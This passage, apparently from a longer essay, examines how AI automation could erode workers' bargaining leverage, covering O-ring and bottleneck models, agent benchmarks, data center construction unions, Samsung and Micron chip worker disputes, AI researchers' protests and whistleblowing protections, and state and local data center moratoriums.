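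The economist Michael Kremer developed the underlying idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the qualities of the steps multiply together. If ten steps each go right 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of the products are good. If machines do nine of the steps perfectly, 95 percent are good, and a one-point improvement in the remaining human step raises the total by a full point instead of about 0.6. The economist David Autor, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), concluded that automating some steps generally raises the value of the remaining human steps. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the model to the tasks within one job, such as cooking, where following most of a recipe isn't enough.

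Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the rest and do them better. Workers' income can therefore rise during partial automation, and the common indices that add up a job's automatable tasks overstate how many people will lose work. The model also predicts sudden change, because automating one task alters the payoff from automating the others. A firm may wait while the technology steadily improves, then automate several tasks together. Workers would get little warning from the firm's past behavior.

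Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to whole economies and calls the tasks that hold back the others weak links. His argument can be illustrated by assuming that tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of one half. If the tasks that make up 10 percent of costs became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 11 percent, a factor of 1/(1 − 0.1). If 90 percent became free, output would rise tenfold and then stall. Nearly all income would go to whoever did the remaining tasks, because the others would be too cheap to earn much.

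People would keep that income only while the remaining tasks required human labor. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy, logistics and policing are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. In the paper's model, computers eventually take over every bottleneck. Until then, people earn a premium for bottleneck tasks that computers can't yet do, and the premium vanishes when computers learn the last of those tasks.

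After that point, people's work and computers' work add together instead of multiplying. A general strike today would bring output close to zero, but in Restrepo's final economy it would subtract only what the strikers themselves produced, a share of the total that shrinks as computing grows. As long as skill and computing were the only scarce resources, wages as a whole would still be higher than before AI, even though workers would have almost no power to disrupt anything.

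How soon that could happen depends partly on computing capacity. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By that measure, the computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The real limit is much higher, because the capacity figure dates from 2023 and AI systems already do a good deal of office work with far less computing than a brain is thought to use. But a shortage of computing could still protect some workers for a while after AI can do their jobs.

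*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also finds that wages rise with early automation and collapse as it nears completion, unless enough difficult tasks always remain. The last stretch of automation could be long, because in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, a share that halved between year 10 and year 20 wouldn't halve again until year 40. The last crews might then keep their position for most of a career.

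Manley notes that the number of American bank tellers doubled from about 300,000 in 1970 to around 600,000 by 2010, because cash machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. By 2024 only about 347,400 full-time tellers were left. Phone banking caused the decline without automating the rest of a teller's job, because customers stopped visiting branches. A crew that controls a choke point can lose its leverage in the same way if the product no longer needs its task.

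### Whether firms automate the most troublesome crew first

In the ten-task example, the crew with the most leverage has the task that machines learn last. A manager would rather automate that crew's task first. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, give reasons to think managers do something like this. They use "rent" to mean pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere, whether it comes from bargaining, licensing or a firm's own policy. Rents make workers more expensive without making their tasks harder for a machine, so firms have an extra incentive to automate jobs that pay rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation displaced American workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere.

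A crew that could win $900,000 a head would be an obvious target for automation, and a firm might spend millions on research to replace it. Still, a firm can automate only the tasks that machines can do. Port employers would like to automate lashing, the job of securing containers on a ship's deck with steel rods, but people still do it by hand at most automated terminals because the work is awkward and the ships differ. This protection weakens as AI becomes more general. If one system can learn most tasks with some extra training, the order of automation depends less on engineering and more on which workers cost the most.

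A lone human step also slows down the steps around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps in which AI can run several neighboring ones without a person in between. A person in the middle breaks the chain and adds two handovers, so a firm may automate that step even if a person does it better.

For these reasons, workers at a bottleneck do better to bargain with their leverage while they have it than to count on keeping it. The last crew would be wise to trade that leverage for job guarantees, as New York's printers did, because a raise stops when the job ends.

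### How much work AI agents can finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can replace people on complete jobs. It contains 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis, mostly from freelancers who had done them for paying clients. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

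In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. The company's previous model in the same line had reached 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent.

The O-ring arithmetic helps explain the steep rise. If every project had ten steps that all had to go right, a score of 2.5 percent would mean the agent got each step right about 69 percent of the time, and a score of 41.3 percent would mean about 92 percent. Reaching 99 percent on each step would raise the score to 90 percent. A worker who watches an AI fail at a few steps may therefore badly underestimate how close it is to finishing the job.

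An agent that fails at 59 percent of projects can't yet replace a design studio's staff, because somebody has to find the failures and redo them. But it can weaken a strike, because a studio that kept two-fifths of its projects going with AI would lose much less money each day and have more time to look for substitutes for the rest.

Firms already seem to be hiring less where agents are useful. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) combines 34.8 million American job advertisements with records of how much AI computing people bought. It measures each firm's exposure by how closely its share price moved with the use of AI agents. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a tool that greatly extended what agents could do, growth in job postings fell by a further 4.73 percent over six months at firms one standard deviation more exposed. The drop was concentrated in non-senior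 jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, since investors may mark down firms that were about to cut hiring anyway, but firms' own statements about using AI broadly matched the measure.

There is also some evidence that people can't escape to another trade. In the study by Azar and colleagues, workers in the most exposed occupations became 2.8 percentage points less likely to move from one job to another in a year, a fall of 29 percent. Whether they left also depended less on pay, which lets employers pay less without losing staff. The study found no rise in long spells without work, so these workers were staying in their jobs rather than leaving the workforce.

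Earlier machines usually affected one trade at a time, so an English farm laborer near a manufacturing town could look for work there. AI that can do the work of designers, programmers, translators and accountants all at once leaves each of them fewer other jobs to move into. It may also weaken the leverage of people whose work it can't do, because displaced office workers can apply for their jobs. The port watchmen of Los Angeles would be easier to replace if a guard company had thousands of applicants. An electrician or a crane driver is safer, since an accountant would need months or years of training to replace either one.

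New demand offsets some of this. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that clients are setting larger budgets and asking for more hours on projects that involve AI. Freelancers who can do that work may gain leverage while others lose it. But the skill is new, and agents may soon do the work too.

### Physical work and human company

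Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical labor or dealing with people, so the index doesn't cover much of what nurses, plumbers and dockworkers do. AI is also getting better at controlling robots. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test of robot control, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and its predecessor 27.6 percent in Anthropic's own tests. Real robots drop things and meet obstacles that a simulation leaves out, so the scores are better evidence of the pace of progress than of what a robot could do on a building site.

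The larger obstacle is that robots have to be manufactured. An employer can give a software agent to ten thousand staff overnight, but a warehouse that wants ten thousand robots must order, install and maintain them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, when the world had more than three billion workers. Some physical jobs are changing faster. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in American cities, and Aurora had begun hauling freight without a driver in Texas. But a trucking company facing a strike next month can't buy a driverless fleet in time, and its drivers keep their leverage until a competitor has one.

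Acemoglu et al. (2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots produced about 15 percent more than similar firms and employed 4 percent more people, while the share of their income that went to workers fell by about 5 percentage points. These firms still need workers, and a given raise now takes up a smaller share of their income, both of which help workers in a dispute.

Imas, quoted in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, expects employment to move toward work "where the human element is part of the value." His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists and live performers. These workers may be very hard to replace with AI because customers want a person, but they still have little leverage if customers can easily wait. If a singer refuses to perform, for example, the concert can take place next month.

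Care and teaching are harder to postpone than craft brewing, and the essay is too quick to group them together. A nurses' strike endangers patients within hours. A teachers' strike is disruptive partly because parents have to stay home from work, which would matter less if their work lost its value. Parents would still be angry and still vote. Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers will last. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

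If power depends on being able to stop material production, the essay also has to explain why countries where most people work in services have stayed democratic. It argues that truck drivers, dockworkers and similar workers hold that power on everyone's behalf. In France, services make up about 80 percent of the economy, but strikes in the rest can still paralyze the country. If so, most people's leverage already depends on a small number of jobs, and robots matter more to it than office software does. The essay admits that its theory is hard to disprove, since it predicts no trouble until machines do nearly all the material work.

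### Which vetoes last longest

AI can defeat a strike, a choke point or a license, but it must do something different in each case. The table lists them from least to most durable.

| Source of leverage | What AI must do to defeat it | What else can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Strike by a large workforce | Enough of the work to make the stoppage bearable | Strikers run out of money; managers or new hires fill in |
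| Choke point | All of one task, reliably, or make the task unnecessary | Another route; substitutes trained in advance; a government order |
| License | No ability is enough | A change of law, a waiver, or a way to reach customers outside the law |

A large strike is the veto most exposed to AI, because AI doesn't have to be as good as the strikers to weaken it. The American government broke the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike without restoring the full flight schedule. An AI that finishes two-fifths of a firm's projects already helps, and customers may accept worse service over none for a few weeks. Workers who do their jobs on a screen will lose this leverage first.

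A mostly reliable machine isn't enough to replace the crew at a choke point, because one truck that an automated gate can't identify may block the road behind it. AI therefore has to handle the rare cases as well as the common ones, which usually takes much longer to develop. But the crew is usually small, so an employer can train substitutes in secret or pay an engineering firm to work on automating the crew's one task.

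A licensing requirement still applies when AI can do the licensed work. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, leaves out rules that might stop firms from automating lawyers' and judges' work, and lists them as a separate bottleneck to add later. Separating them makes sense, because more computing and better algorithms don't change a statute. Opponents of a licensing rule have to get the law changed, win a waiver as Doctronic did, or sell the service as information.

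Better AI makes all of those easier to argue for, because each trial in which AI outperforms doctors weakens the claim that patients are safer with a doctor. Since a company needs only one willing professional to sign, a license protects some doctors' jobs for longer than it protects the profession's ability to set terms.

Because laws last, workers have reason to get rights enacted while they still have leverage. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, calls for laws that require employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about introducing it, along with new bargaining rights and board seats for workers. A duty to consult is weaker than a license because the employer can listen and still go ahead, but it would not lapse when employees became easy to replace.

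A rule requiring a worker can last long after the worker's skill is needed, as happened with firemen on American railroads. Firemen fed coal to steam locomotives, and they had no fire to tend once diesel engines replaced steam between the 1930s and the 1950s. Their union's agreements kept them in the cab, and the railroads could not begin to eliminate most of the jobs on freight trains until an arbitration board allowed it in 1963. A 1907 Arkansas law still required a fireman on many freight trains. The railroads sued, arguing that the extra men did nothing for safety, but in 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld the law and left the state's legislators to decide whether trains still needed firemen.

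## The workers AI developers depend on

Most of the leverage held by dockworkers, actors and doctors has not extended to the companies that make the machines. A law that keeps a fireman on a diesel train, for example, does not restrain the company that builds the engine. To restrain an AI developer, a group has to control something the developer needs, such as data centers, chips, or researchers who know how to train models.

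### Who builds the data centers

Electrical work is the largest part of building a data center. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main American electricians' union, says in *Essential to the Future of AI* that electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70 percent of what a typical data center costs to build. That money presumably pays for switchgear and cable as well as wages, so the percentage overstates labor's share of the cost. But a data center is useless until it has power, so the electricians could hold up the whole project.

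Electricians are also slow to replace. An apprenticeship usually takes four to five years, and about 20,000 electricians retire each year, according to *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (Fore, 2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calls the shortage of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's data centers in the United States, and some of its electricians travel 75 miles to work. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of workers, but Oracle denies this.

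It is less clear how much of this workforce a union could call out on strike. Mark McManus, president of the UA, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told the Associated Press (2026) that an internal survey found UA members on more than 90 percent of American data center projects. The UA's *Data Centers* puts the figure at 93 percent, but only for major projects that reported a contractor award. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, thinks the workforce probably resembles that of commercial construction generally, which is about one-third unionized.

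Both figures could be right, because a project counts toward the UA's total if one union contractor laid pipe there, even if nonunion crews did everything else. Union strength also varies by region. Hsu's *Union electricians welcome data center boom* reports that Local 26 of the IBEW, which covers the Washington area, says it builds 97 percent of Virginia's data centers. A developer that lost those crews could build its next data center in a state with weaker unions, but it couldn't move one already under construction.

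A long strike by electricians would slow both the development and deployment of AI, because the same data centers can train models and serve customers. No American building union has threatened such a strike to restrain AI.

### Why the building trades oppose a halt

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new data center construction until AI safeguards were in place. The IBEW responded in May with a memo that urged its members to lobby Congress against any such ban. The positions of the main labor organizations, mostly from Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), follow fairly closely from what their members do for a living:

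| Organization | Members | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBEW | About 900,000 electrical workers | Opposes a halt; wants labor standards on projects |
| North America's Building Trades Unions | More than 3 million construction workers | Promotes data centers; has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft |
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Backs the halt |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | Its president wants a slowdown, but the union hasn't endorsed the bill |
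| American Federation of Teachers | Nearly 2 million | Wants safeguards without a halt |
| American Association of University Professors | Professors | Backs the halt |
| AFL-CIO, the main union federation | Nearly 15 million | Wants union labor on the sites, and tech companies to pay their share of energy and water costs |

Jamie Brown of National Nurses United said that hospital executives were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and replace nurses' judgment, and called the spread of AI data centers a public health crisis. Nurses can hurt a hospital by walking out, but data center construction doesn't depend on their labor. The unions whose members build the data centers want the work to continue.

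The building trades unions now work with AI companies as well as lobbying on their own. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols 2026), the IBEW, the UA and three other construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and the data center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance in September 2026. The group plans campaigns in seven states and hopes to prevent moratoriums by agreeing on standards with state and local officials.

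The members' finances explain much of this. Data centers account for close to half of Local 26's work and at least 40 percent of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in the Columbus, Ohio, area. Hsu interviewed a fourth-year apprentice who makes $43 an hour and had just gone up to 60 hours a week. He would earn $1,720 for a 40-hour week, but with overtime he earns at least $3,010. Construction workers also remember the 2008 recession, when, Fore notes, nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members had no work.

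McManus gives another reason, telling the Associated Press that data centers "would still be getting built" if his union refused to build them. That is plausible if the workforce is one-third union. The claim is harder to believe given that his union works on nine projects in ten, because a refusal would delay most of them for months at least. He may mean that developers would eventually find other pipefitters and not return to the union, which is probably what his members fear.

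Construction unions have another kind of leverage, political support, which they can withhold without their members losing wages. Bloomberg Law reports that they often supply the support a developer needs in a town where data centers are unpopular, by turning out at council meetings and talking to local lawmakers. Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, spends hours at such meetings. That support is valuable because, according to the Gallup poll Hsu cites, seven in ten Americans don't want an AI data center in their area.

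Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that public opposition puts construction unions in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and the sharing of profits. So far, unions have mostly used that position to improve the terms of the work. According to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro proposed standards, written with union leaders, that would require developers to pay prevailing wages, submit training plans and create at least 200 construction jobs. A developer can meet all of these standards without changing anything about the AI that its data center runs.

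Building workers have refused work for other people's sake before. In Sydney between 1971 and 1974, the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers Federation imposed more than 40 "green bans," refusing, at residents' request, to demolish historic houses or build over parkland. The bans held up billions of dollars of development, and much of what they protected survives. The bans succeeded partly because a building boom gave members work on other sites. They ended after the union's national leadership took over the branch.

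American electricians have some of the same advantages, since hospitals and power plants need them too. But union crews on large American projects usually work under agreements that forbid strikes, and their leaders support the projects. Stephen Lerner, an organizer who helped create the Justice for Janitors campaign, urged unions to oppose data centers instead in an essay that Portside republished as *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

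Some electricians refuse data center work on their own. In WIRED's *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, one IBEW member said he would find it very hard to accept such a job even after a long spell without work. But when someone refuses, the union can offer the job to the next person on its list.

Unions are also helping to end the shortage that gives them leverage. Google gave $10 million to a union-backed training program and expects it to expand the supply of electricians by 70 percent. Applications for commercial apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places. If a union kept places scarce, nonunion contractors could train the applicants it turned away, so it has good reason to expand. But a walkout in five years would probably hurt developers less than one today. Electricians also have little leverage over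 a finished data center, because it takes far fewer of them to run one than to build it.

### Chip workers and the profits from AI

Samsung and its rival SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to Newsday (2026). Every AI server needs these chips, and factories elsewhere have little spare capacity to replace lost output. SK Hynix had agreed to put 10 percent of its annual operating profit into employee bonuses. After Samsung's workers saw the payouts, membership in their largest union rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026).

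On 23 April the union held a rally at Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant, and many workers skipped the night shift that followed. Memory chip output fell by 18.4 percent that night, and output in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, fell by 58.1 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%*. Samsung made no official statement, and Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026) attributes its similar figures to the union.

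The gap between the two businesses' losses is a rare measure of how automation affects a strike. A memory line makes a few standard chips in huge numbers, and once it is stable it runs mostly by itself. A foundry makes dozens or hundreds of different products at once and needs skilled people at many steps. The same protest therefore cut the foundry's output by about three times as large a share. One night is too short to show how the automated lines would perform in a long strike, when faults and missed maintenance would build up.

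The union then called an 18-day strike starting on 21 May. TrendForce reported that analysts thought it could cut the supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers, by 3 to 4 percent and of NAND, which stores data, by 2 to 3 percent. One estimate put the loss at around 1 trillion won ($660 million) for each day production stopped. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned of up to 100 trillion won in damage to the economy. An expert at a Korean research institute told Newsday that the strike would have raised memory prices and delayed AI infrastructure investment in other countries.

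The government threatened to force a settlement using emergency powers. A court ordered the union to keep enough staff at work to prevent damage to equipment and materials, since half-processed silicon wafers spoil if they wait too long. Even so, Samsung had reportedly begun winding down production before the two sides reached a deal on 20 May, hours before the strike was due to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal*.

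The deal made about 78,000 employees eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each this year, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026). If all of them received that much, the total would be about $29 billion, or three-quarters of Samsung's operating profit for the first three months of 2026. Leaked transcripts suggest that Samsung had already offered memory workers $477,000, and far less to those in the loss-making logic chip business, so the strike threat didn't win all of this money. A company negotiator suggested afterward that Samsung had agreed to spread the bonuses more widely.

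Nearly 74 percent of voting members approved the deal. But workers in other divisions thought it favored the chip business, and a smaller union asked a court to block it. By early June the main union had lost so many members that it reportedly no longer represented a majority (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*).

Workers at Micron, the American memory company, made similar demands in Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates* (2026) describes its factories there as an important source of high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI servers. The Taoyuan union planned a strike to coincide with mediation between Micron and a larger union at Taichung. The day before, the Taichung union signed its own agreement with Micron and the two called off the mediation, AsiaOne's *Micron, Taiwan union sign deal,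 withdraw from mediation* (2026) reports. The Taoyuan union still held a one-day strike on 22 October. About 70 percent of its members then voted down a profit-sharing offer, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal* (2026). The union has just over 2,300 of the 12,000 Micron workers the two unions represent, so the strike probably had little effect on supply.

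Some workers outside chip companies can also interrupt chip supply. In June, a strike by South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted construction of new Samsung and SK Hynix plants (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Concrete sets within hours, so builders can't stockpile it before a strike.

The demands of Samsung's chip workers were about their share of the money from AI, and the settlement makes them less likely to want AI development to slow. It gives them a performance bonus system that lasts ten years. If governments or developers slowed the construction of AI systems during that time, demand for memory would probably fall, and so would the bonuses.

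### What AI researchers have refused

Researchers and engineers at AI companies are the only group of the three that has tried to stop its employer from doing something with AI. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage with software, and Google supplied some of the AI. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

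Maven was then a small contract for Google, reportedly worth at least $9 million, and the company was competing hard for researchers who could easily find other jobs. Keeping the contract would have hurt Google more than the revenue was worth.

But the protest affected only Google. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 it awarded Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million to develop the system. That April Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. The staff had won a policy that Google could change without their agreement, whereas a union contract would at least have lasted until the next negotiation.

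In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much leverage researchers can have when nearly all of them act together. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, so they could have left for good without losing pay. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors left the board.

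The employees also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman are still disputed. But OpenAI had given its nonprofit board power over the business so that the board could put safety ahead of profit, and the staff defeated the one body that could legally overrule management.

Researchers who object to a developer's plans have more often resigned one at a time. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than humans quit, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. A resignation can slow one company a little, but the researcher usually joins another company building much the same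 thing.

A union might let staff refuse work they object to without quitting. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2026 staff there voted to seek union recognition. Even a recognized union would find it hard to strike over a military contract, because British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. American labor law also gives much clearer protection to employees who act together over their working conditions than to those who object to a customer.

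On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. A strike at one company would mostly help its competitors, which is a good reason to appeal to a government that can restrain all the companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The letter may have made that easier, though Amodei had his own reasons to want common rules. By early December no such rules had taken effect.

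### AI that does AI research

Researchers may not keep the leverage they had in 2018 and 2023. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and people tend to hand over what they expect an agent to manage, so the figures probably overstate how much of a researcher's whole job the agents could do.

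The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, although the company's own cost would be lower. During a strike, OpenAI could keep much of this computing running, with managers and the remaining staff directing the agents.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data in November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published version, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

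For now, this may give the remaining researchers more leverage. Each of them directs more work than before, so the company loses more progress when one is absent for a day. But a walkout like the one OpenAI's employees threatened would do less damage if agents kept many of the experiments going, and the company could recover by hiring far fewer people. The researchers most likely to keep their leverage are those who choose what to work on and notice when results are wrong, and there may not be many of them.

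Developers will probably need electricians for longer than researchers, because AI can't yet wire a building but is learning research quickly. Electricians' unions want construction to go ahead, though, while some researchers want to slow AI development. Like New York's printers, those researchers have a reason to bargain early, perhaps for a staff veto over certain uses or a seat on the board.

### Whistleblowing and testimony

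Staff also know things that outsiders don't. An employee who reports that a company hid safety test results can cause trouble for it even if an AI could do the employee's job. But the report has an effect only if it reaches somebody with the power to act on it, such as a regulator, court or legislature.

Departing OpenAI employees once risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about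 risks.

Former employees have since used what they know in more formal settings. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In April 2025 a dozen former employees asked a federal court to let them file a brief against OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had power over the restructuring. The former employees could explain why the restructuring mattered, but their brief was only one of several pressures. Elon Musk was also suing, and other groups had lobbied the same officials.

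The legal protection for people who speak up depends on where they work and what they report:

- **California:** Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other employees in the state have protection when they report a breach of the law.
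- **United States:** Securities law protects employees who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors, and can pay them a share of the penalties. It doesn't help someone whose employer told investors the truth about a dangerous project. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees who report dangers to the public, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.
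- **European Union:** Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports that a company has broken the AI Act.
- **United Kingdom:** A 1998 law protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a danger to someone's health or safety and that doing so is in the public interest. It applies to every kind of business, so the staff of Google DeepMind in London don't need an AI law to rely on it.

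The California law's limits matter because much of what worries researchers is legal. An engineer in California who builds training systems may have no protection for reporting a model they think is unsafe if they can't point to a broken rule, though a safety tester at the same company probably would.

Whistleblowing is also less useful against a company that employs fewer people. Former AI employees have been able to describe problems in public because people doing the work noticed them. If agents run the experiments and write up the results, only two or three employees might see a safety test that went badly, and the company can easily guess which of them talked.

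## Permits, ballots and supplies that do not depend on labor

An AI company that gets by with fewer employees still needs land, electricity, chips and money. The people who control these things can withhold them even if they have never worked for the company. A town council can turn down a data center because state law gives it that power, a chip maker can decline to sell because it owns the chips, and voters can ban a building by majority vote. An AI system that did a council member's job perfectly would still have no vote on the council.

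For vetoes like these, the replacement time is however long a company needs to find another town or supplier, or to get the law changed. AI may shorten this time a little, for example by drafting permit applications faster. A town that refuses loses some tax revenue and jobs, but its council members' pay stays the same.

### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the warehouse-sized kind that AI companies use. It stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for any data center that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The moratorium has no fixed end date, according to the law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It lasts until the state finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities,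 which Hochul expects to take about a year.

The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists quantum computing among the exempt kinds of research. The order also exempts any project whose application the department had accepted as complete before 14 July. It doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs only a town's approval can go ahead.

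The legislature had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, set separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and require a public hearing before any future permit. Hochul had not signed it as of 2 September (Hughes, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, 2026). A developer could avoid her order by designing a 49-megawatt data center, but a later compromise with the legislature might still cover the project.

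By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, roughly the output of 12 large nuclear reactors. Many of these data centers will probably never be built, but Governor Kathy Hochul's moratorium probably does delay a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County. A Hochul staffer said the state expected the order to affect projects that still needed discretionary permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

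### Local bans and the November ballots

Cities and counties had acted before the state did. Counts of local moratoriums differ, but all have grown quickly. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* reports a list that grew from 55 active moratoriums in April 2026 to 183 by August. According to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, most are pauses that give officials time to write standards, and a patchwork of local rules costs developers time and money.

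Some local governments restrict data centers before any developer arrives. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after companies approached its neighbors, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one through 2031 to protect its water supply, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The opposition crosses party lines. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, wants a statewide pause, although her state has almost no data centers, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026).

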